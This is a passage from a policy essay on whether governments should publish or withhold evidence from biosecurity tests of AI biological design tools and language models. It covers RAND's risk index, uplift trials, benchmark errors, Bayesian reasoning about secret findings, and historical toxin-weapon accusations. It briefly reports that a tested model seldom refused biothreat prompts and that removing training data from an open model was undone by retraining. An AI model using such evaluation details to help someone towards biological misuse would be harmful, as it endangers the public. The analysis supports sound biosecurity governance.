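|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
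| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

Reviewers might score the invented finding about the open design tool 4, 3, 3 and 2 on the likelihood questions, because the tool is free but the extra training takes skill. They might score it 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the impact questions, because the task is only a small part of what an attacker would have to do. The averages are 3 and 2. If anchoring leaves them unchanged, the finding falls into the intermediate group, where Atanda and colleagues place their own example with the same scores. The agency would publish the result but leave out the training method and any sensitive data.

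The grid works less well for unlikely disasters, as its designers acknowledge. It can give the same likelihood score to probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent. If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. Atanda and colleagues recommend extra care with such cases, perhaps including a direct calculation of expected deaths. But for AI and pandemics, nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of a hundred, so two honest reviewers could follow the procedure and still disagree about whether to publish.

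Difficult cases can go to an independent review entity, a board with members from inside and outside the organisation. It can recommend full publication, publication with the methods removed, restricted circulation or, rarely, no release or no research at all. The board is less independent than its name suggests, because the organisation's leaders decide when to convene it and whether to take its advice. A government agency that copied this arrangement would still decide for itself what to keep secret. However, Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions log their decisions and reasons, and consider publishing anonymised case summaries or overall statistics.

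The procedure starts before the research does, which suits a testing agency because once its testers have produced a dangerous design, it can no longer choose not to do the research. Late attempts at secrecy can also make matters worse. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public dispute over whether a result should have been published draws attention to the result and reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear.

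### The Global Risk Index

RAND's European arm faced the same choice with real tools in 2025, when RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. The index rates tools by how far someone could misuse them.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) starts from 1,131 tools in eight categories, ranging from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. Of these, 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. The research team judged that 367 might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, then picked 57 of those for individual assessment to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. The team gave each one a composite score based on its capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and how easily people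 could get it.

The team put 13 tools in the top group, for which it recommended action, and 15 in a middle group, for which it advised considering action. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the top group, or at least eight tools, were open source.

The slides summarise this as "nearly 1 in 4", but that is a share of the 57 tools. The team chose those tools partly for their advanced capabilities, so the figure is weak evidence about biological tools in general. A tool's place in the top group is also not based on laboratory tests or red-teaming. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which tools to assess more closely, and calls for urgent testing of the priority ones. A government that restricted a tool because of its rating would be acting before anyone had done that testing.

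The index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) inferred that this was a deliberate precaution. They wanted to find out which American and British rules applied to the protein engineering tools, but without the names they had to assemble a substitute list during a weekend hackathon. They identified 42 models from American institutions and 11 from British ones in a public dataset of 361 protein models. Their list left out some of the best-known tools, including ESM3. They also withheld the data linking tools to risks from their own public files.

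Leaving out the names offers only modest protection, because an attacker could assemble a list like this too. Still, a list of 53 protein models is much less useful to an attacker than a list of the 13 tools that experts consider most worrying. Withholding the names hurts the developers of those 13 tools, who cannot learn from the published index that their tools are on the list, let alone challenge the scores.

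Secrecy markings are not always a reliable guide to what is sensitive. Some of the slides, including the one with the recommendations, are on a public website with the words "NOT CLEARED FOR PUBLIC RELEASE" still on them, presumably left over from a draft. These slides contain nothing that looks likely to help an attacker.

RAND Europe is turning the index into a continuing service. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a platform that will eventually search the web for new tools, use a language model to help sort them and send the most worrying to experts. The page labels the 13 tools "Red" and the 15 "Amber". A public website will carry summaries and charts, but only trusted governments will have access to the detailed assessments.

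RAND plans a calculator that will let developers enter a tool's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk, along with suggested safeguards. The estimate will not certify that the tool is safe. A developer could get a reassuring estimate while officials read a much less favourable assessment of the same tool. Keeping the official assessments separate might help protect them from attackers, but it also withholds details that scientists need, many of which would be harmless in public. RAND could reduce the problem by showing developers the assessments of their own tools.

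### Information that is already public

Critics of secrecy object that much of the supposedly dangerous information is already in journals and public databases, so withholding it inconveniences scientists without stopping anyone else. There is some historical evidence on both sides. Atanda and colleagues recount that in 2001 al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group used the open literature to put together a rudimentary laboratory, but public information was evidently not enough for the large-scale release it wanted and never achieved.

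The main reply is that scattered facts can be much less dangerous than the same facts in one place. Lewis and colleagues compare them to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many of the others remain unknown, and the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find. If a harmful project needs five pieces of information and four are public, a report that reveals the fifth makes all of them available. So the more that is already public, the more careful an agency should be with what is left.

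Even a report with no new facts could help an attacker by showing which four papers, out of many thousands, belong together. The Frontier Model Forum expects that AI systems may increasingly combine public literature and software. An attacker with such a system would have less need of a government report to make these connections, so withholding the report would achieve less. But a single missing piece of information would matter more, because the system could quickly assemble the others.

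But the reply only works for information that is a piece of the puzzle, and the number of volunteers in a trial and the margin of error are not. Lewis and colleagues suggest that information should count as highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could already do with what is widely available. This test applies the idea of uplift to the report instead of the model. An agency that wants to withhold a detail should be able to explain, at least internally, what someone could do with it that they could not do before.

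### Faults that developers do not know about

A second objection is that developers cannot repair faults they do not know about. The usual answer is for the tester to notify the developer privately and tell the public later or never. This can work well. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI corrected the fault that SecureBio had found in it.

Withholding results works less well for biological design tools. OpenAI could change a model on its own servers, but Zakaria points out that nobody can recall an open tool once people have it. Many tools also have no safeguards to repair. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, reports that 3 per cent of 375 tools have any safeguards. A developer who learned of a problem could add protections to the next version or decide not to release it, but the old version would remain in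 use.

The people who could reduce the danger are often not the developers. When Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed protein sequences could get past the screening of DNA orders, the remedy was better screening. An agency with a similar finding might have to warn DNA suppliers, vaccine researchers and health officials in several countries, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very hard to control even after it is given to a government on a need-to-know basis.

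The agency may also overlook the person who could help most, or who could show that the finding is wrong. In 2013, researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. Because there was no treatment, they got permission to publish without its genetic sequence. This was responsible given what they knew, but it limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

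They do not conclude that scientists should publish everything. The worst likely outcome with the toxin was a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, so the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. They contrast it with an Australian experiment, published in 2001, in which a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice. If the same approach worked with smallpox, the result could threaten civilisation, so the case for publishing had to be much stronger. Defenders of secrecy can reasonably argue that a finding about AI and pandemics is more like the mouse virus.

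The toxin researchers acted in good faith, though, and were still wrong about the danger. An agency could make the same mistake about a design tool. Telling the developer its result in private would reveal the error only if the agency also shared enough of its evidence for the developer to find it.

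## The case for public evidence before restriction

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, asked how it should assess AI models for chemistry and biology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* invited case studies and recommendations, and by early December several groups that build or use biological design tools had replied. They said nobody yet had good evidence about what malicious users could do with the tools. They did not object to testing, but they wanted that evidence before any restrictions.

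### What scientists told the government

One reply came from members of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories whose laboratories have developed several design tools, including RFdiffusion. Its director, Jeffrey Gray, endorsed the reply. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) accepted that people could misuse design tools and wanted the government to make better tests a "top priority". They wrote that measures against misuse "should be based on empirical evidence".

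Those calling for public evidence wanted a test to start from a plausible attacker, with particular skills, money and motives, and find out what the model adds to the methods the attacker already has. They also wanted it to allow for the difficulty of turning a computer design into a working weapon. A high score alone may mean little, because most of the worrying abilities are also useful. A model that predicts how well a virus binds to human cells could help someone find a dangerous variant or help a company develop a treatment.

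Restrictions can also hinder research more than officials expect. Small academic groups may be unable to check who uses their software, so a rule requiring such checks might make a tool unavailable to everyone. Without a tool's code, scientists cannot reproduce the results published with it or adapt the tool to their own work.

Some of the demand for evidence comes from distrust. Google DeepMind cited safety when it withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a tool that predicts the effects of mutations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Some scientists doubted that safety was the only reason. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, scientists protested in an open letter, and a DeepMind employee then announced that the weights would follow within six months. Critics questioned how serious the original reasons had been.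 A company made these decisions, but NIST's failure to publish its own 2024 red-teaming study gives scientists little reason to trust government officials more.

Curtis and colleagues also surveyed their community. Most of the 51 people who answered the relevant question did not find past safety justifications for restricting protein design tools credible. Yet opinions varied widely on whether such restrictions are sometimes justified, and about half of the respondents had seen at least one paper whose safety or security implications worried them. The survey is good evidence that the distrust exists, but about three-quarters of the answers came from a single European conference where participation was voluntary, so it is a poor guide to how common the distrust is.

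The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a public-private partnership, was more concerned about the quality of the tests. According to its *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), methods for assessing these models were not yet well established, and their results did not reliably correlate with laboratory results. EBRC worried that an inaccurate test could make a dangerous tool look safe. Such a test could also lead a government to restrict a harmless one.

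Groups that wanted more oversight conceded some of this. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted certain biological models evaluated before release, but acknowledged in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) that very few public methods existed for doing so. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), answering an earlier NIST request on behalf of SecureBio, called for capability thresholds and possible limits on open release. But they also told NIST that the models of the time did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, citing studies by RAND and OpenAI. Both studies were public, so people who wanted tighter rules and those who feared them could argue from the same results.

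The two camps have since moved closer on how broad any restriction should be. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes restricting some of the data that developers use to train biological models. The proposal would leave the vast majority of biological data easy to obtain and replace each developer's private judgement with a deliberative process for deciding which kinds of data are most open to misuse.

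### Seeing the data, repeating the test and contesting the threshold

Scientists who ask for "the evidence" may want any of three things, and an agency could provide one without the others.

Some who call for public evidence want to see the data, meaning the scores, the baseline and the number of people or attempts. They would still have to trust that the testers ran the experiment as described.

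Others want to repeat the test, which requires the tool, the task and the method. ESM3's developers published a test of their protein model that comes close to allowing this. They trained an open version without certain viral sequences and compared it with the full version at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. They checked the predictions against laboratory measurements that other scientists had already made public. According to the Johns Hopkins researchers, removing the data made the model worse at the viral task without unduly harming its work on other proteins. Outsiders can repeat the open model's half of the experiment, but the developers had not publicly released the full model, so nobody could repeat the other half without their help.

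The Johns Hopkins center wanted the government or a third party to extend this approach into a standard set of tests for models that generate sequences or structures. One of its reasons was that giving every developer the same tests would be fair.

A scientist can also accept every number in a report and reject its conclusion, because a threshold is a judgement about how much danger is too much. The computing threshold in President Biden's executive order was public, and biologists used public facts to criticize it. Curtis and colleagues pointed out that GEMME, one of the most effective programs for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, can be trained in minutes on an ordinary laptop, so a rule based on computing power would never have caught it. If the threshold had been secret, the government might not have heard this objection until the rule was in force.

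Curtis and colleagues knew of no evaluation of a biological model whose designers had decided beforehand what result would call for action. An agency that sets its threshold after seeing the score can make any tool pass or fail. Curtis and colleagues suggested that researchers commit to an evaluation plan before doing the analysis, as some scientists in other fields already do. An agency could likewise set and publish its threshold before testing begins. EBRC warns that a very specific threshold could point attackers to a dangerous capability, so the public version might have to be more general than the one the testers use. It would still need to be precise enough for developers to tell whether their tools are close to it.

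### Peppin and colleagues' review of the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough sceptical reading of the public evidence. It examines whether language models might help people find information and plan an attack, and whether design tools might help them create something harmful.

On language models they compared four studies. Soice and colleagues ran the earliest, in 2023, and RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic followed.

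| Study | Participants | Compared with internet alone? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic (Claude 3) | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, significance unclear |

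Peppin and colleagues found faults in all four studies. Soice and colleagues had no internet-only group, so they could not tell whether the students needed a language model. RAND did not say which models it tested, and Anthropic left out much of its method. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies, so they are less independent than they look. All four dealt with information and planning, which are early stages of an attack. Nobody had measured whether better information leads to more success at later stages.

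Peppin and colleagues concluded from this that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a study that finds no significant uplift may have had too few participants to detect it. They also write in the caption to their comparison that every study with an internet baseline found a non-significant increase, but their entry for Anthropic lists the significance as unclear. Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models and would benefit from lighter rules, but others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

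They had even less evidence about design tools, because they found no experiment that tested whether one would help an attacker. They relied instead on how the tools perform in ordinary science. Several studies had found that AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful for drug discovery than structures measured in a laboratory. Training data is scarce and expensive, and using a design tool well takes skills, materials and equipment that few people have. There were no known cases of real-world harm. They judged that the tools posed a limited risk for now, mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

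This argument is reasonable, but an unreliable tool can still help someone. An attacker with a good laboratory could test many candidates to find one that works, as biologists already do. Peppin and colleagues also recommended paying more attention to models built for biology, and wrote that dismissing the possibility of harm "would be irresponsible".

The review also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. In the December 2024 preprint, Peppin and colleagues cited OpenAI's view that its o1 models posed limited risk because they gave experts no new knowledge. In the June 2025 conference version, they replaced this with OpenAI's finding that a newer system, deep research, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. They also added Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed people on several biology tests. Their overall conclusion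 stayed the same, but because both versions are public, anyone can compare them and judge whether it should have changed.

### Two trials with beginners

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators did not know who was in which group until after they had registered their statistical plan, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

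Of the people with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The language models made no detectable difference to the main result, though the people who had them did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

Because Hong and colleagues published the numbers, a reader can check what the trial rules out. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the models' true effect could be anywhere from lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a very large effect, but the models could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

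In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding and agent tasks, usually one each. People with language models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet.

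The two results are compatible. A language model can supply the answer to a written question, and the participant only has to recognise it and copy it down. In a laboratory, the participant also has to handle the materials properly, notice when something has gone wrong and keep going for weeks. Hong and colleagues ran their trial because written tests do not show whether beginners can get expert help from a model and apply it.

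Their main measure was also demanding. If a procedure has three steps and beginners manage each of them half the time, only about 12 per cent will finish. If a model raises their success at each step to 60 per cent, about 22 per cent will finish. A trial with 75 people in each group could easily miss that large improvement. The study by Zhang and colleagues has a different weakness. Ten people can produce hundreds of answers, but we learn less about beginners in general from those answers than from the same number given by hundreds of people.

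The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews research for governments, takes a position between the two. It concludes that controlled studies and new tests suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

Neither trial tested design tools. The laboratory result still applies in part, because somebody who has a dangerous design must also make it, and Hong and colleagues showed that beginners rarely complete that kind of work. But the main concern with design tools is that an expert who already has the laboratory skills might use one to do something that older methods could not, and a trial with beginners cannot measure this. The coding and agent tasks are slightly more relevant, since agents increasingly operate design tools on a user's behalf. Both trials also used models that newer ones have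 since overtaken, and readers can take this into account only because the trials were published with dates.

### Evidence about design tools

Experts still disagree about how much risk design tools add. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes one group who consider current tools highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and another who think AI will very probably make attackers significantly more capable. Members of the first group also complain that there are few robust models for assessing biological risk.

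Some published figures sound more conclusive than they are. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a finding that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential. This matches the share of tools in the top group of RAND's index, which is based on ratings rather than laboratory tests.

The best public evidence of a specific weakness concerns the first Evo model. Its developers left some viral data out of its training, but EBRC reports that other researchers needed only weeks to train the published weights on viruses that infect humans. That is good reason to doubt that leaving out data will protect an open tool for long. It does not show that the retrained model could design anything dangerous, which a government would need to know before restricting it.

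*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an expert workshop. The workshop put biologists, security analysts, terrorism experts and officials into groups of four or five. Each group first proposed an AI capability for monitoring the environment and the population for disease. Its members then played well-funded attackers deciding whether to acquire the capability, and finally officials who had to put it into use safely.

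The groups found that the capabilities they had proposed were not very useful for designing harmful agents, and made an attack slower and more complicated than simpler methods would have. The more realistic danger was that someone might feed the monitoring system false data, causing many false alarms that could hide a real attack. A government worried only about dangerous designs might have restricted access to the software and left the data unprotected.

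Nobody at the workshop tested a real tool, though, and the groups imagined systems for detecting disease, so their conclusion does not show that RFdiffusion or Evo 2 is safe. It does suggest that a general fear about "biological AI" may be wrong about a particular tool, and that people with different expertise can find this out in a day if they are told what the tool does.

### Errors that outsiders find

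Outsiders have found serious errors in well-known tests of AI. Esvelt and colleagues suggested multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, as a starting point for assessing biological knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) reported errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined. Some questions were unclear, and others had the wrong official answer. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers.

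Suppose a secret test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will score 80. If the threshold for concern is 85, the agency will declare a very capable model safe. Such errors usually make a model look less capable than it is, so people who favour restrictions have as much reason as anyone to want outsiders to check the questions.

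Biological tests are harder to check than most because their designers often restrict them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) introduces 107 evaluations that measure how well AI agents perform and how they handle biosecurity risks. Its designers made two paired examples public and restricted access to the full set, in line with what they call accepted practice in biosecurity research. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot tell from two examples how many of the others contain mistakes.

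Testers can still disclose a lot about how they worked. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put 1,010 prompts to an openly available language model and had 15 experts rate its answers. They withheld the model's name because it seldom refused, and naming it could have shown attackers which model to use. But they reported discarding some nonsensical answers, including a few in which the model took the name of a bacterium to mean Brussels sprouts. They also disclosed that one of their two rating programs had a fault that made it skip some questions. Three experts had used that program, and the team checked that the ratings they had already entered were sound.

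All of this helps readers judge the study without helping an attacker. An agency might correct a similar fault in a classified evaluation just as carefully, but the people affected by the result could not know that it had.

### When proof would be dangerous

The main objection to demanding public evidence is that a convincing demonstration of misuse could create the danger it was meant to prove. EBRC, which represents many of the scientists whom restrictions would affect, accepts much of this argument and recommends controlling access to detailed methods, test questions and results.

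This is a good answer to anyone who would accept only a laboratory demonstration. Curtis and colleagues do not ask for one. They note that none of the evaluations they knew of included laboratory confirmation, which they call "expensive and potentially dangerous".

The reply is much less persuasive against scientists' other requests. Hong and colleagues studied a sensitive laboratory skill and published their success rates, and ESM3's developers published a comparison on viral proteins using data that was already public. When the real task is too dangerous to describe, an agency may still be able to publish a test on a harmless substitute. EBRC itself suggests that a description of how a model was evaluated could accompany the model's release, partly to justify decisions such as restricting access. The description could also state when the testers set the threshold.

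The danger of publishing some results distorts the public record, and scientists who ask for evidence should take this into account. It is usually safe to publish a finding that a tool is of no use to attackers, but it may not be safe to publish that a tool is very useful to them. Even if every tester is honest, the published studies will therefore tend to look more reassuring than the complete set. Peppin and colleagues reviewed only public evidence, so their failure to find proof of danger from design tools is weaker support for safety than it would be if researchers published everything. If a government waits for proof that it can publish, developers may release a dangerous tool that nobody can recall.

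## How far a withheld finding should persuade an outsider

A government might tell the scientists who built a protein design tool that it tested the tool and found it dangerous, but tell them nothing else. This announcement would still be evidence that the tool is dangerous. Its strength depends on how likely the agency would be to announce the same thing about a harmless tool, which outsiders rarely know.

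### How much an announcement should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to apply with odds. A probability of 10 per cent, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For an agency's announcement, the rule is:

odds after the announcement = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the agency announces a danger when a tool is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so when a tool is harmless.

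Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a particular tool is dangerous, and believes that the agency raises the alarm about 90 per cent of dangerous tools (its hit rate) and 20 per cent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Of 1,000 such tools, 100 would be dangerous, and the agency would raise the alarm about 90 of them. It would also raise the alarm about 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 270 announcements would be true, so an announcement raises her probability from 10 to 33 per cent. This multiplies her odds by 4.5, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

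These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative and not estimates of how CAISI or any other real agency performs. Changing only the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate | Probability of danger after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 83% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |

Once an agency has raised an alarm, its hit rate matters less than its false-alarm rate. An agency with a hit rate of 45 per cent would miss most of the dangerous tools, but if its false-alarm rate were 2 per cent, its announcement would still raise the biologist's estimate that a tool is dangerous from 10 per cent to 71 per cent.

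People who start with different opinions about the risk should still disagree after hearing the agency's finding, even if they trust the agency equally. If the agency's rates are 90 and 20 per cent, someone who began at 1 per cent should move only to 4 per cent, while someone who began at 30 per cent should move to 66. Experts already disagree widely about the risk from design tools, so an announcement without evidence is unlikely to settle the argument.

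The false-alarm rate covers everything that could lead an agency to announce a danger that does not exist, not just laboratory mistakes. Suppose the agency gives each tool ten tasks and announces a danger if the tool exceeds the threshold on any of them. If each task has an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the agency has about an 18 per cent chance of announcing a danger when the tool is harmless. An official could truthfully describe each task as very reliable, and an outsider who did not know there were ten would be far too easily persuaded. The rate would be higher if the agency chose its threshold after seeing the scores, or if the officials announcing the danger already wanted a restriction.

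An agency can also be right that a tool exceeds its threshold but wrong that the tool would help anyone make a weapon. The biologist presumably wants to know whether the tool would help someone make a weapon, so she should use the false-alarm rate for that claim, which may be much higher than the rate for the threshold claim.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a second reviewer examines the tool and agrees that it is dangerous. If she has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the agency, and her errors are independent of the agency's, the odds that the tool is dangerous rise by another factor of 4.5, which takes the probability from 33 to 69 per cent. If she disagrees, the probability falls from 33 to about 6 per cent, because a reviewer with these rates would clear 80 per cent of harmless tools but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones.

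A reviewer who would agree with the agency whether or not it was right gives an outsider no further reason to believe its finding. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proves a general version of this in *Experts*, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The weight of a second person's agreement depends on how often he agrees when the first is right, divided by how often he agrees when the first is wrong. A follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that the guru is right do not change. The ratio is also 1 for a reviewer who agrees only 80 per cent of the time, if he is just as likely to agree with a mistake as with the truth, so occasional disagreement is not enough to make a reviewer useful.

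Many real reviewers would fall in between. If a reviewer endorsed 95 per cent of the agency's true alarms and 60 per cent of its false ones, their endorsement would raise the probability that an alarm is true from 33 to 44 per cent.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. He can reach his opinion by a separate route, such as running his own experiment, or he can start from the first expert's reasons and look for objections that the first expert never considered. In a test of a design tool, a reviewer could repeat the experiment with her own task and answer key, or check the full report for errors. A panel of scientists with security clearances might do either. But if ten panel members only listen to the agency's briefing, their agreement adds very little evidence.

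In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that dependent opinions can add something, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is sound if the second person is equally likely to endorse true and false claims, but that may not be true even for someone who does no checking. A scientist who backs only agencies she knows to be careful gives outsiders some evidence about any agency she backs, though they would learn more if she repeated the test.

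### What silence gives away

If an agency is more likely to withhold alarming results than reassuring ones, its silence about a tool is some evidence that the tool is dangerous. Suppose it tests 1,000 tools with perfect accuracy, and 100 of them are dangerous. If it publishes 80 per cent of its reassuring results and none of its alarming ones, it will publish results for 720 tools and say nothing about the other 280. Those 280 include all 100 dangerous tools, so the agency's silence about a tool raises the probability that the tool is dangerous from 10 to 36 per cent.

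This is slightly more than the 33 per cent that an outright announcement produced in the first example. The calculation assumes that outsiders know the agency tested the tool. If they think there was only an even chance that it did, silence is easier to explain and raises the probability to just 16 per cent. This gives an agency some reason to hide that it ran a test. If an agency usually publishes within three months, outsiders can infer almost nothing from a week of silence but a lot from a year of it.

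CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments altogether, so its silence about a particular model is not evidence that the model did badly. But if the agency in the example stopped publishing, outsiders would still think each of the 720 harmless tools had a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, a suspicion that its results would have removed.

### Trusting experts whose reasons are hidden

To use Bayes' rule, an outsider needs some idea of the agency's false-alarm rate. If she cannot see the tests, she has to estimate that rate from what she knows about the testers.

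In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argues that people can rationally believe an expert when they cannot assess, or even understand, the expert's reasons. They need good reason to think that the expert has good reasons, for instance because he has done the necessary research. Someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

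Hardwig argues that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence that the expert's claim is true. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi rejects this claim but agrees that experts depend heavily on one another. The calculations above fit Almassi's position better, because an announcement counts as evidence in them whenever the agency is more likely to make it about a dangerous tool than a harmless one. But on either view, a government can give people good reason to believe a finding without publishing the evidence.

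Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that these objections matter much more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument itself.

A secret test puts scientists in the position of laypeople. The developer of a design tool may understand it better than anyone at the agency, but she can't criticise an experiment without seeing it. She can only ask about the agency's motives and competence. Officials may find this cynical, but she has few other objections to make while the evidence is secret.

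Goldman is more hopeful than Hardwig that a novice can find reasons to trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, how others rate them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are the least useful guide to whether an outsider should trust a secret finding. According to Goldman, a novice who cannot follow a technical debate can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other answers none. But an agency may have an excellent answer that it is not free to give. Credentials are easier to check, as long as the agency says who did the testing.

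An expert's interests are often fairly easy to discover too. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A testing agency might have an interest in raising alarms or in avoiding them. If alarming results help it win a larger budget, outsiders should give its alarms less weight. If it answers to an administration that worries about slowing AI companies down, an alarm is more convincing, because the agency had a reason not to raise it.

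Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people cannot yet check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day can. Findings about AI tools may never be checkable in this way. If a government restricts a tool and nobody misuses it, the restriction may have prevented an attack, or the tool may have been harmless all along. The closest thing to a track record is the record of earlier government claims about biological and toxin weapons, some of which outsiders eventually checked.

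### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union's allies of using toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill. The US government said it had found mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, on a leaf and stem from the region. It later published a summary of its case but kept much of the intelligence behind it classified.

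Outside scientists could still examine samples of the yellow material and study where it came from. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, and several colleagues found that it was full of pollen and concluded that it was wild bee droppings. Government laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the original finding of toxins.

Wampler and Blanton (2001) write in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that the accusation was eventually found to be unsubstantiated. The bee droppings discredited the best physical evidence for it, though they do not prove that every refugee was mistaken about being attacked. The US government did not withdraw the accusation. The Federation of American Scientists complained, when it published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*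 (1988), that officials were still repeating the accusation every year without addressing the evidence against it.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

A second American accusation, attacked in the same issue of the journal, turned out to be right. In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million. The United States blamed a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet Union blamed infected meat.

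The first secret American reports were cautious. According to Wampler and Blanton, in October 1979 the CIA regarded an accident at a weapons site as only one possible explanation for the rumours it had heard. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

By March 1980 most US intelligence analysts attributed the outbreak to an accident at the site. The secret *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, by the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, argued that the number of victims pointed to more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require. It concluded that there was a high probability of an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence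 of current production inadequate.

The analysts also counted the Soviet government's silence as evidence that the epidemic was not natural, because the government usually announced natural ones. This was the only finding they marked as unclassified. The declassified copy still omits a few words about where some of the information came from, so readers cannot judge how good the sources were.

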